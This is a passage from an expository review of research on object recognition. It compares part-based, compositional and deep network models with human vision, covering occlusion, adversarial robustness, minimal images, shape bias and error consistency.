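The second step is a more flexible form of the pooling that networks already did. Suppose a part's filter responds with 2 at the expected position, 5 one step away and 9 three steps away, and the penalty is the square of the distance. Subtracting the penalty gives 2 − 0 = 2, 5 − 1 = 4 and 9 − 9 = 0, and the layer outputs the largest, 4. An ordinary max-pooling layer that covers one step in each direction would output 5, because it in effect sets the penalty to zero inside its window and to infinity outside.

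The conversion is exact, so the rewritten model gives the same answers as the original and is just as interpretable. The conversion works because the search takes a fixed number of steps. Models that repeat their search until the score settles, such as the interpretation model, can't be turned into a network of fixed depth in this way.

With the part model in this form, Girshick and colleagues could replace its inputs. The original used the directions and strengths of edges. The new version used deep convolutional features from the fifth layer of a network trained on ImageNet. They ran both with and without parts on the 2007 images:

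| Input to the model | No parts | Eight parts |
|---|---|---|
| Edge directions | 25.2% | 33.7% |
| Deep convolutional features | 43.3% | 44.4% |

Replacing edge features with deep features raised the score of the model without parts by 18 points. Adding eight parts raised the score by 8.5 points with edge features but by only about one point with deep features. The best version scored 45.2% and had no explicit parts, though each deep feature could shift its position slightly. R-CNN scored 44.2% with nearly the same features and no fine-tuning. Much of R-CNN's lead over the old part model therefore came from better features, and most of the rest came from fine-tuning the network, including its later layers.

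Girshick and colleagues suggested that the deep filters were already acting as parts, in which case eight more movable rectangles would add little. One filter responded to cats' heads, another to human faces and another to the upper left quarter of a circle. The experiment doesn't test named parts or the richer relations of the interpretation model, because its parts had no names and its only relation was position. In 2017, *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network for Object Detection* put movable parts back inside a network to improve both the labels and the boxes, again without anyone marking the parts.

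### Interpretation as a check on a network

Ben-Yosef and colleagues tried a different combination, using a network to find candidates and their interpretation model to check them. They used the same 19-layer network that they had used to find hard negatives, and tested it on 120 pictures of horses' heads and 200,000 patches of other things. With its threshold set low enough to accept all 120 horses' heads, the network also accepted 1,943 of the other patches.

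They then ranked the 2,063 accepted pictures by the network's score and by the interpretation model's score. The interpretation model's ranking was better, with an average precision of 0.87 compared with 0.78 for the network's. A random order would have scored about 0.06, so the network was already separating most of the horses from the rest.

This is evidence that named parts and relations can correct a network's mistakes, but not that they could replace the network, which had already rejected 99% of the wrong patches. Nobody reported how the interpretation model would rank all 200,000 patches. Ranking them all would have taken about a hundred times as long and given chance arrangements of edges about a hundred times as many opportunities to score well.

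The test also somewhat favours the interpretation model, because the researchers chose its relations by studying patches that the same kind of network got wrong. A fairer comparison would have used a second network trained specifically on the first one's errors. The published comparison covers only the horse's head, and the gain might be smaller for an object such as the man in a suit, where the added relations helped less.

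### Partly hidden objects

Some later researchers built part structure into the network itself to deal with conditions in which ordinary networks fail, such as occlusion, where something in front hides part of the object. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) kept the convolutional layers of a standard network and replaced its final classifier.

Their replacement starts with a dictionary of feature vectors that occur often in the training images. Many entries correspond to a recognisable piece of an object, such as the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus. For each category, the program learns how likely each entry is at each position, with separate maps for different viewpoints. It also learns what features look like in pictures that contain none of the objects, which gives it a rough model of whatever might be in the way.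 The score for a category is

score = Σ max(Eᵢ, Oᵢ)

where Eᵢ measures how well the object explains the features at position i, and Oᵢ measures how well something in front of it would.

Suppose a fence hides half of a car. At four positions, the car model scores −1, −1, −9 and −9, for a total of −20. The bus model scores −4.5 at each position, for a total of −18, so without an obstacle model the program would choose the bus. Now suppose an obstacle model scores −4 everywhere, and the program uses the higher of the object and obstacle scores at each position. The car's total becomes −1 − 1 − 4 − 4 = −10 and the bus's becomes −16, so the program chooses the car. It can also mark the two positions where the obstacle model fitted better than the car model, although the training images had only category labels.

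The compositional model and the network it was built on both correctly classified 99.7% of photographs of unobstructed vehicles. When pictures of other objects covered 60% to 80% of the vehicle, the network's accuracy fell to 55.9% and the compositional model's to 83.3%. Both had trained only on fully visible vehicles.

The compositional model's advantage shrank when the network was trained on partly hidden objects. On real photographs in which other things hid 60% to 80% of the vehicle, the compositional model scored 91.8% and the network 73.9%. Training on images with artificial obstacles pasted over them raised the network's score to 89.0%, leaving a difference of only two of the 73 test photographs. Pasting obstacles onto training images may therefore be a simpler way to handle partly hidden vehicles, although it made the training set five times as large.

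Kortylewski and colleagues also ran tests with larger numbers of ImageNet categories, including animals. For these tests, they trained the ordinary network on images with random patches blanked out, but did not train the compositional model on such images.

| Categories | Network, nothing hidden | Compositional model, nothing hidden | Network, 60–80% hidden | Compositional model, 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
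| 25 | 98.6% | 97.2% | 20.7% | 29.1% |
| 50 | 97.7% | 95.4% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| 100 | 97.1% | 94.2% | 10.5% | 16.0% |

The compositional model was more accurate than the deep network on heavily hidden objects in every case, but both did badly. On fully visible objects, it was less accurate than the deep network by 1.4 points with 25 categories and 2.9 points with 100. The researchers expected to improve on this by modeling animals better, since their parts move relative to each other.

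The dictionary entries are only partly readable. People supplied names like "top of bicycle wheel" after training, as with the contour fragments of Shotton and colleagues. The map of hidden areas is easier to check, because a reader can see whether it matches the fence.

### Adversarial changes

A network can also fail on an image that looks normal. An adversarial change is a small alteration of the pixels, often invisible to people, calculated to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates these altered images throughout training and trains the network to classify them correctly. This tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images.

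*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2022) added named parts to this defence. A segmentation network marks the parts in the photograph, and a very small network classifies the object from the resulting map alone. In one version, the small network receives five numbers for each part: a confidence, two coordinates for its centre, and its spread in height and width. The two networks are trained together, and training penalises errors in both the parts and the category. The whole system has 26.7 million weights, compared with 25.6 million in the ordinary network it was tested against.

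The attacks could change each colour value in the image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose versions of the two systems so that the part-based one did about as well as the other on unaltered images, or slightly better.

| Dataset | Network, unaltered | Part-based, unaltered | Network, attacked | Part-based, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet (11 categories) | 90.6% | 90.8% | 7.7% | 24.1% |
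| Cityscapes (people and vehicles) | 96.7% | 97.1% | 52.5% | 63.0% |
| PASCAL-Part (5 categories) | 80.2% | 88.5% | 12.6% | 29.5% |

The part-based system resisted attacks better on all three datasets without losing accuracy on unaltered images, though attacks still succeeded most of the time on two of them. A stronger form of adversarial training raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack on Part-ImageNet to 37.7%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 74.7%. With the same training, the part-based system scored 39.2% under attack and 86.5% on unaltered images, so its main advantage in this case was higher accuracy on unaltered images.

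Most of that benefit came from the part labels. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same design without them, it scored 78.1% on unaltered images and 39.9% under attack. On unaltered images, the design alone added about three points and the part labels added another eight. *Feature Averaging* (2024), a theoretical paper on why networks are easy to attack, reports a similar benefit from more detailed labels.

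The system was also more accurate than the ordinary network on images that had no adversarial changes but differed from the training images. In a separate experiment without adversarial training, its accuracy on objects pasted onto the wrong background was 65.1%, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary network. On blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images, its accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 82.3%.

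Successful attacks usually left the outlines of the parts intact but changed their names. The part map for a dog might still show a head and legs in the right places but label them as another animal's. The classifier then gives the wrong category because of these labels, and a person could notice the mistake by comparing the part map with the photograph.

### Named regions in eye scans

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, also tested a similar two-stage system, using three-dimensional retinal scans produced by optical coherence tomography. A segmentation network turns each scan into a map of tissue types. A second deep network uses this map to estimate the probability of different diagnoses and how urgently the patient should see a specialist.

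The system learned from 14,884 scans of patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its referral recommendations were at least as accurate as those of experts on a range of diseases that threaten sight. A system that uses named regions can therefore be as accurate as experts, at least in a field where specialists already agree on which regions matter.

They also made it much quicker to adapt the system to another type of scanner. Scanners differ in how they render the same tissue, and patients differ in how a disease appears. According to De Fauw and colleagues, a single network that has to handle every combination typically needs millions of labelled scans. In their system, the segmentation network handles the differences between scanners and produces a map that doesn't depend on the device.

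A doctor can check the tissue map against the scan. The segmentation stage also produces several alternative maps, which can reveal where the scan is ambiguous. Another deep network then makes the diagnosis from the map, and this step is harder to check than a tree or a weighted sum.

### From a few categories to a thousand

Sitawarin and colleagues regarded the effort of labelling parts as the main limitation of their method. For PartImageNet++, annotators spent 8,000 hours on about 91,000 newly marked photographs, or a little over five minutes on each. At that rate, marking all 1.3 million training photographs in ImageNet would take more than 110,000 hours.

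Rougher part labels can work nearly as well as exact ones. On Part-ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues' system scored 85.6% on unaltered images when they trained it with exact outlines of the parts, 84.1% with boxes around them and 82.6% with only their centres. All three beat the ordinary network's 74.7%, with about the same resistance to attack. Boxes worked less well on PASCAL-Part, where accuracy fell by 11 points. The researchers could also mark parts in only a tenth of the images and have another segmentation network label the rest, with almost no loss.

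Li and colleagues used this last method to extend part labels to all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Their 2026 paper expands a 2024 conference paper that introduced the dataset and tested part-based recognition on it. They trained a segmentation network on the hand-marked images and used it to label the remaining training images. The recognition network needed these automatic labels to outperform an ordinary network with no part labels, which scored 67.1% on unaltered images and 38.1% under attack. With only the hand-marked parts, the recognition network scored 65.5% and 33.0%. Adding the automatic labels raised its scores to 67.8% and 39.1%. Li and colleagues suspected that, without the automatic labels, the network had adapted too closely to the few images with marked parts.

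Li and colleagues use parts only during training. They attached small extra layers to an ordinary network at three depths and trained these layers to predict the part map, which pushed the network towards features that make the parts easy to locate. They then removed the extra layers, so the finished network is as small and fast as before. Its accuracy, averaged over four kinds of attack, rose from 19.3% to 20.8%. On the three attacks for which they report both, outlines of whole objects gave a little under half the benefit of part labels.

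A gain of 0.7 points on unaltered images is much smaller than the nearly 12 points that Sitawarin and colleagues found with 11 categories. The number of categories is probably not the only reason, because Li and colleagues also started from a stronger ordinary network, trained it against attacks half as large, and had far more images. They found similarly small gains where images were scarce. When a program had to choose among five new categories after seeing one example of each, part information raised one method's accuracy from 73.8% to 74.7% and another's from 62.8% to 64.0%.

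Li and colleagues also tested Sitawarin and colleagues' two-stage design on all 1,000 categories. It scored 67.3% on unaltered images and 38.7% under attack, slightly better than the ordinary network and about half a point worse than their own design. Keeping a part map therefore reduced accuracy very little even at this scale, but the network needed 60.9 million weights instead of 25.6 million, because the map has a separate layer for each of some 3,300 kinds of part. Li and colleagues' own design has no part map after training, so it can't provide one as an explanation.

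Much of the information in the map at this scale is also the object's category. The dataset treats a cat's head and a bird's head as different kinds of part, so a network that correctly labels a cat's head has already recognised the cat. The map shows a reader where the head is, but not why the network labelled it as a cat's.

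## Minimal images: where people and models stop recognising an object

Two systems can classify equally many images correctly and still rely on different details. Researchers can compare those details by removing a little of a picture at a time and noting when each system stops recognising the object. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) did this to find minimal images in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*. They concluded that people use features and processes critical for recognition that the computer models of the time lacked.

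### How the search worked

Ullman and colleagues started with ten grey pictures of different objects, such as a horse, a ship and a pair of glasses, each 50 image samples across. They showed each picture to people online. If at least half of the viewers named the object, they made five reduced versions (four crops and one at lower resolution, each a 20% reduction) and showed them to other people. They repeated this with each version that was still recognisable until they reached minimal images.

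Five successive crops reduce a picture from 50 samples across to about 16, close to the average size of a minimal image. The researchers enlarged every patch to the same size on the screen and gave viewers as much time as they wanted. One picture could contain many minimal images, some showing a small piece of the object in detail and others showing most of it at very low resolution.

Each person saw only one patch from each picture, because someone who has just seen a whole horse can easily guess what its muzzle is. The experiment therefore had to be very large. The researchers' web page, also called *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, lists 3,553 patches. With about 30 viewers per patch, that is more than 100,000 answers, and each person could give at most ten. The web page reports about 14,000 online participants, and Ben-Yosef and colleagues report a total of over 15,000.

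### The recognition gap

The recognition gap is the share of people who recognise a minimal image minus the share who recognise its reduced version. If 90% recognise the first and 20% the second, the gap is 0.7. The search guarantees that recognition falls below 50%, but the fall could be as small as from 52% to 48%. It was usually much larger, with an average drop of 0.57 from each minimal image to the least recognisable of its five reduced versions.

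Ullman and colleagues also tested five kinds of computer model on minimal and reduced images: a model of the brain's visual pathway, the deformable part model, two other classifiers based on local features, and a deep convolutional network. On the same images, the average gap in recognition between the minimal and reduced versions was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models, according to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). The deformable part model was one of those that didn't show the human drop, so movable parts alone don't produce it.

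The size of the human gap also shows that people tend to stop recognising an object at the same point. If each viewer stopped at a different step, the recognition rate would fall gradually. A drop of 0.71 in one step means that most viewers stopped at that step. Ullman and colleagues took this as a sign that different people represent objects in similar ways.

### The interpretation model's gap

Ben-Yosef and colleagues suspected that the sharp drop occurs because a small crop can remove a part or break a relation between parts. If so, their interpretation model should show a similar drop. They collected new pictures of horses' heads and men in suits, and again used online viewers to find 12 minimal and 20 reduced images in each category. They then compared the model with a 19-layer convolutional network trained on similar examples.

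Both programs produce a score, so the researchers set a threshold for each, above which an image counted as recognised. They chose the threshold so that the program accepted about the same share of minimal images as people recognised. For the man in a suit, people recognised the minimal images 88% of the time on average, so 11 of the 12 scored above the threshold. The program's gap is the share of minimal images above its threshold minus the share of reduced images above it.

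| Category | People | Interpretation model | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's head | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Man in a suit | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.37 |

A gap of 0.37 means the network still accepted 11 of the 20 reduced pictures of a man in a suit, since 11/12 − 11/20 is about 0.37. The interpretation model accepted about three. For the horse's head, the difference between 0.75 and 0.20 amounts to 11 of the 20 reduced pictures. These are large differences, but the nearly perfect match with people is partly luck, because one reduced picture changes a program's gap by 0.05.

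The match is also weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose some of the model's relations by comparing minimal and reduced images from the same categories and looking for what the reduced ones lacked. The test images were new, but the minimal and reduced ones probably differed in similar ways. The researchers did not train the model to reject reduced images, since its negative examples were pictures of other things. Even so, the match would be more convincing if they had chosen the relations using some categories and measured the gap on others.

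The model's search may also contribute to the drop. The program can't leave a part unmatched, so when a crop removes the left edge of a tie, the program has to match some other edge instead. That edge is unlikely to run parallel to the right edge or end at the knot, so several relations can fail at once. A program that requires every part could therefore show a sharp drop even if its relations differed from the ones people use.

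### Removing one relation at a time

To test how single relations affect human recognition, Ben-Yosef and colleagues first redrew a minimal image as a line sketch or as a cartoon with at most five shades of grey. The drawing kept all the contours and regions that the model uses, and the researchers checked that people could still recognise it. They then changed one contour or region so that the model no longer detected a particular relation, while the model's other measurements stayed the same. To remove a dark or bright spot, they instead recoloured three or four pixels of the minimal image itself to match the surrounding pixels.

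They tested each relation on five pairs of pictures. These are the recognition rates for one example of each:

| What the researchers removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp corner where the tie's outline meets the knot | 57% | 14% |
| Straightness of a bicycle's contours | 74% | 23% |
| Position of a bird's eye inside the surrounding contours | 89% | 48% |
| Matching appearance of two regions | 91% | 23% |
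| Dark spot | 67% | 32% |
| Bright spot | 58% | 19% |

Recognition fell by an average of 0.41 across the five pairs for the corner at the tie knot. The drops for the other five were also statistically significant.

These experiments are better evidence about human vision than the matching gaps, because the researchers changed something specific and observed the effect on people directly. But the experiments are small, and the researchers chose which relations to test from those that had helped their model most. It is also hard to change only one thing in a drawing. Rounding off the corner of a tie, for example, also makes the whole outline look less like a tie. A useful control would change the drawing by the same amount but keep all the relations intact. If recognition fell much less in the control, the loss of the relation would be the likelier cause of the original drop.

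The results also apply only to pictures that people can barely recognise. A complete photograph of a horse contains many clues, and Ullman and colleagues point out that losing one then has little effect. A person may need the dark spot of the eye to recognise a 15-sample patch but not to recognise the whole animal.

### When the network chooses the images

Funke and colleagues objected to how the 2016 study compared people with models. That study used human answers to find the minimal images, so these images marked the point at which people fail. A network might fail just as suddenly at a different point.

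Suppose people stop recognising a horse when a crop reduces the picture from 20 samples to 16, while a network stops when it goes from 40 to 32. A test at 20 and 16 samples shows a sharp drop for people but none for the network, which has already failed at 20. A test at 40 and 32 reverses the result, because people recognise both pictures. Whichever system the experimenters use to choose the pictures will therefore seem to be the one with the sharp drop.

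Funke and colleagues repeated the search, replacing the human viewers with BagNet-33, a network that classifies a picture by adding up evidence from separate patches of 33 by 33 pixels. At each step, the program cropped the picture or lowered its resolution and continued with the version that the network classified best. It stopped when the network gave the correct category a probability below 0.5 for every reduced version. On the pictures from the 2016 study, the average gap was 0.99. For the pair of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step. The gap was also large on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

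Funke and colleagues' test was strict in one respect, because it compared each minimal image with the best-recognised of its reduced versions, while the 2016 study had used the worst-recognised. However, 0.99 for a network and 0.71 for people don't measure quite the same thing. The first is a change in one network's probability, and the second is a change in the share of viewers who gave the right answer, which shrinks if they lose the object at slightly different steps. The results show that networks can have sharp drops, but not that these are sharper than one person's.

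Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, found sharp drops in confidence with a different method. They trained 16 networks, one for each patch size from 32 pixels across, the whole picture, down to 2. Each network had to find the most informative patch of its size in a small picture and classify the picture from that patch. For 3,492 of 5,000 test pictures, confidence in the correct category fell by more than 0.5 between two neighbouring patch sizes. Some of these drops may reflect differences between the separately trained networks.

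The critical size varied a lot, even among pictures of the same kind of object. This may partly explain why earlier tests found only a gradual decline in networks. If confidence falls from 1 to 0 at 20 pixels for one picture and at 12 pixels for another, the average falls in two steps of 0.5. With hundreds of pictures, the average falls smoothly even though confidence drops sharply for each picture.

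Sharp drops are therefore not unique to people. They also don't show that a recogniser uses relations between named parts, because BagNet-33 has no named parts and cannot compare distant parts of an image. Ullman and colleagues' claim that the missing features are "critical for recognition" goes too far. Funke and colleagues note that people do badly on some patches that networks recognise, which doesn't show that people lack something critical for recognising objects.

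Despite the objection, people and networks still differ in where they fail, and Funke and colleagues agree that the two depend on different minimal features. The objection also does little to weaken the interpretation model's result. The model had no role in choosing the test images, so selection by people can't explain why its scores fell where human recognition fell. The main reason to doubt the result is still that the researchers had studied similar pairs when they chose the model's relations.

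### Moving the picture by one row of pixels

In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) searched for sudden failures in network recognition without using human answers. Ben-Yosef had also led the work on the interpretation model. They had three networks, VGG-16, Inception and ResNet, classify every possible square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs. They counted an answer as correct if the true category was among the network's five best guesses. In one test they moved each region by one pixel, which removes a row or column at one edge and adds another at the opposite edge. In a second test they made each region two pixels smaller.

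People can hardly see the difference between two such regions, but the networks sometimes classified only one of them correctly. ResNet was the most sensitive of the three. When the region was 80% as wide as the photograph's shorter side, shrinking it by two pixels in at least one direction changed whether it was classified correctly for almost one region in 50. For regions 20% as wide, the rate was almost one in 12. The closest equivalent to a human minimal image is a region that is misclassified whichever way it is shrunk, and about one in 250 of the 20% regions met this condition. Shifting the region by one pixel had a similar pattern of effects.

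Most regions kept the same outcome, and about half of the changes were from wrong to right. These changes in outcome are still surprising because the changes to the image were so small. Human minimal images occur only when very little of the object is visible, and the reduction that disrupts recognition is 20%, whereas the networks could change their answer about a region that showed most of the photograph.

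Srivastava and colleagues tested whether too much sensitivity to an object's exact position could explain this. They took a smaller network and widened its pooling regions, the neighbourhoods from which it keeps only the largest value. Wide pooling removed nearly all of the changes in the network's answer when they moved a complete object across a black background, but it hardly helped when they moved the edges of a crop across a photograph. Moving the crop also changes the picture at its borders, so the network can respond to the new row of pixels as well as to the new position.

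Training on cropped pictures and using standard methods to prevent overfitting both reduced the number of sudden changes, but neither eliminated them. Sharp drops turned out to be more common in the networks than in people, which reverses part of the 2016 conclusion. Networks seem to decline gradually on human minimal images because their own sharp drops occur on different images.

### More recent models

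The networks in these studies date from the mid-2010s or are based on designs from that time, and newer models may behave differently. Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, repeated the experiment with 36 short videos of kitchen work, filmed from the worker's point of view. They cropped the videos repeatedly towards the corners and asked 4,360 people to type what action they saw. A video was minimal if at least half of its viewers recognised the action but fewer than half recognised it in any of the smaller crops.

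The researchers compared people with Side4Video, a 2023 design that adds a small trainable network to CLIP, an image network trained on pictures with captions. They fine-tuned it on 67,179 other kitchen videos. Cropping a minimal video lowered human recognition by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action. The model's confidence in the right action changed much less, ranging from a rise of 2 points for "close" to a fall of 19 for "turn on".

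Funke and colleagues' objection applies here too, because people's answers determined the crops. Low scores are another problem. A minimal video counted as recognised by the model if the model's confidence was above a threshold matched to human accuracy, which for "put" was only about 0.15. For "serve", the model's average change was 0.00 points, with almost no variation between videos. Its confidence in the right answer was probably near zero to begin with, so it could hardly fall. A small gap in such a case doesn't show that the model is robust to cropping.

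The researchers marked the hands, the handled objects and the other objects in every video, and compared what each crop removed. Crops that made people fail had removed an average of 24% of the handled object's original area. Crops that made the model fail had removed an average of 14%, but crops that the model still classified correctly had removed almost as much. The model's failures were more closely linked to the loss of the surroundings.

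In one video of someone putting something down, the model's answer changed from "put" to "close" when a crop kept nearly all of the object and most of the hand but removed 96% of the other objects. Another crop kept only 3% of the object and less than 1% of the hand, but 79% of the other objects, and the model's answer was still "put". In a different video of the same action, the model's confidence rose from 39% to 56% when a crop left less than 2% of the object visible.

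This supports the view that people and models depend on different details, without relying on the size of a recognition gap. It also shows how a correct answer can hide the difference. A kitchen counter makes some actions more likely than others, so a model can often identify the action from the counter without information from the hand.

The researchers also cut each minimal video into five pieces and played them in a different order, keeping the picture area the same. People recognised 129 of the 474 rearranged videos, and the model classified 48 correctly. So for most of the videos, people needed the right order of events as well as the right objects. A still-image model of parts and relations cannot represent that order.

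Results with partly hidden objects suggest that some current models use fragments better than the networks of 2016 did. Tousi and colleagues (2025) compared people with deep networks on photographs of partly covered objects. Vision-language models, which learn from both pictures and text, did better than people on the most heavily covered objects, while most models trained only on pictures did much worse as more of the object was hidden. However, the study tested rapid categorisation, and people recognise minimal images much better when they have a second or more to look and think. It therefore doesn't show how the models would compare with people who had unlimited time, as viewers did in the original minimal-image study.

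## Shape, contours and error patterns in current networks

Minimal images are tiny, and the size of the recognition gap depends on whether people or a network selected them. Researchers often use two other measures to compare people with current networks on larger pictures. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when an image's shape and texture match different categories. Error consistency is how much more often two observers fail on the same images than their accuracies alone predict.

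### Shape against texture

The standard test of shape bias uses 1,200 pictures in 16 categories. An algorithm makes each one by combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, for instance a cat with the skin of an elephant. The answer "cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision. The researchers discard every other answer and calculate

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

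Robert Geirhos and others introduced this test in 2018. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, people classified the images by shape about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 typically classified them by texture 70% to 80% of the time. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) concluded that texture was as strong a cue as shape for the networks tested. The networks encoded short pieces of edge and some relations between them, but apparently not the overall shape the pieces formed.

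Earlier results were more favourable to networks. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and to nonaccidental properties of the kind Biederman used to define geons. This is compatible with the later findings, because a network can encode a good deal about shape and still classify images by texture when the two conflict.

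Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that shape bias can mislead when accuracy is low, because it ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose one network names the shape in one of 1,200 pictures and neither the shape nor the texture in the rest. Its shape bias is 1/1, or 100%. A second network that names the shape in 600 pictures and the texture in 400 has a shape bias of only 60%.

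Shape bias can also rise because texture has become less useful, even if the network handles shape no better. The visual-anagram study tested 86 networks on versions of its pictures in which the misleading texture filled only the object, not the background. Shape bias was substantially higher than on the original pictures, although the networks and the objects' outlines were the same.

### Failing on the same images

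Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured error consistency to find out whether people and networks use similar strategies. Two accurate observers agree on most images simply because both are usually right, so their few errors are more informative. The measure is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

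Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are a and b, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). For two observers who are each 80% correct, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 78% of images, kappa is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.31. Out of 100 images, they both fail on 9, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

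A kappa of 1 means a person and a network fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts. Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answers they give, so if the person mistakes a bear for a dog and the network mistakes it for a truck, this counts as agreement.

The highest possible kappa also depends on the two accuracies. Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 images and a network on 95. Even if the person gets all five of the network's errors wrong too, the two disagree on the person's other 15 errors. Observed agreement is then 0.85, expected agreement is 0.77, and kappa is only about 0.35. So a network that is much more accurate than people can't have a high error consistency with them.

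### Large networks and the effect of blur

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compared people with several large networks on model-vs-human, a standard benchmark of 17 experiments with altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories.

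| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

ViT-22B is a very large transformer, and OpenCLIP was trained on images with captions. Imagen is an image generator. Earlier researchers had adapted it to classify pictures and suggested that its humanlike results came from learning to generate images. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, and tested whether this alone could explain its results.

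Either shrinking or blurring the test pictures raised OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's. Blurring also raised its shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96, the same as people's. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.8 in the same way. Neither network was retrained, so they can't have learned anything new about shape. The blur removed much of the texture that had competed with shape.

Wolff and colleagues argue that blur makes a network's input more like a person's, because the eye and early visual processing pass on little fine detail when a picture appears so briefly. They chose the amount of blur that scored best on the benchmark itself, which could have inflated the score, but a filter based on separate measurements of human contrast sensitivity did nearly as well, with an error consistency of 0.365. Some of the difference between people and networks on this benchmark therefore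 seems to come from the input to the recognition stage rather than from how that stage recognises objects.

The remaining gap, 0.37 against 0.43, is small, but 0.43 isn't the upper limit. It measures how consistently different people fail on the same images. Wolff and colleagues calculated that a classifier that best matched the whole group could reach 0.674. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found that the gap between people and networks is probably real but that the measure is usually too noisy to rank networks. So the difference between ViT-22B and OpenCLIP, for example, probably means little.

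Training can also raise shape bias. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that were blurred at first, roughly as a baby's vision is. One version reached a shape bias of 0.70 and was about two percentage points more accurate than the same network with ordinary training. Another reached 0.83 but was 4.3 points less accurate. Children aged four to six score about 0.88.

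Networks also differ in what makes a picture hard to recognise. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, placed stripes over 80 objects and varied only the colour of the stripes. People did slightly worse with stripes in a colour from the surrounding scene (85.5% correct) than with black stripes (87.4%). Two of the three transformers showed the same pattern, though weakly. The older convolutional networks did worst with black stripes. People had an easier task than the networks because they only had to judge whether two pictures showed the same kind of object, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the accuracies.

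Some networks match people more closely on three-dimensional shape. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* describes networks trained on sequences of views of a scene and information about the viewer's movement, with no list of parts or relations. Without training on the task, these networks picked the odd one out among several pictures as well as people did, and measurements taken from the networks predicted people's errors and reaction times.

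### Objects drawn in broken contours

The interpretation model has hand-written tests for whether two pieces of contour separated by a gap belong together. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks can do something similar without such rules. They extracted the contours from photographs of 48 everyday objects, four from each of 12 categories, and replaced them with separate fragments.

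The fragments were either short line segments that followed the contour or dots, which have no direction. There were nine levels, from 12% to 100% of the fragments that fit along the contours without overlapping. Even at 100%, the outline was in pieces. Twenty-five people saw the segments and another 25 saw the dots. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the 12 categories. The pictures with the fewest fragments came first, and complete contours and colour photographs came last. Guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time.

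The researchers tested 1,038 networks. They used the existing output of networks that already had suitable categories. They also trained a new linear classifier on each network's internal features, using 120 fragmented pictures as examples. This second method is more lenient because it tests only whether the features contain the necessary information.

People and most networks did very well on complete contours and colour photographs, but not on fragments. Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of the people and to those of the 528 networks that others had already trained. The curves give these approximate accuracies:

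| Fragments shown | People | Networks with a new classifier | Networks with existing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

With very few fragments, networks with a new classifier did about as well as people, but people gained much more from each additional fragment. The table shows averages, and some networks did far better. GPT-4o, the only general vision-language model in the study, came close to human performance without any training on fragments. It dates from 2024, so more recent models may do at least as well. People might also have done better with more than 200 milliseconds to look.

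Across all 1,038 networks with a new classifier, accuracy was closely related to the number of images in the original training set (r = 0.81), which accounted for about two thirds of the variation. Computation per image mattered less (r = 0.33), and the type of network was relatively unimportant. Only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. Size alone may not be the cause, because large training sets also differ from small ones in content.

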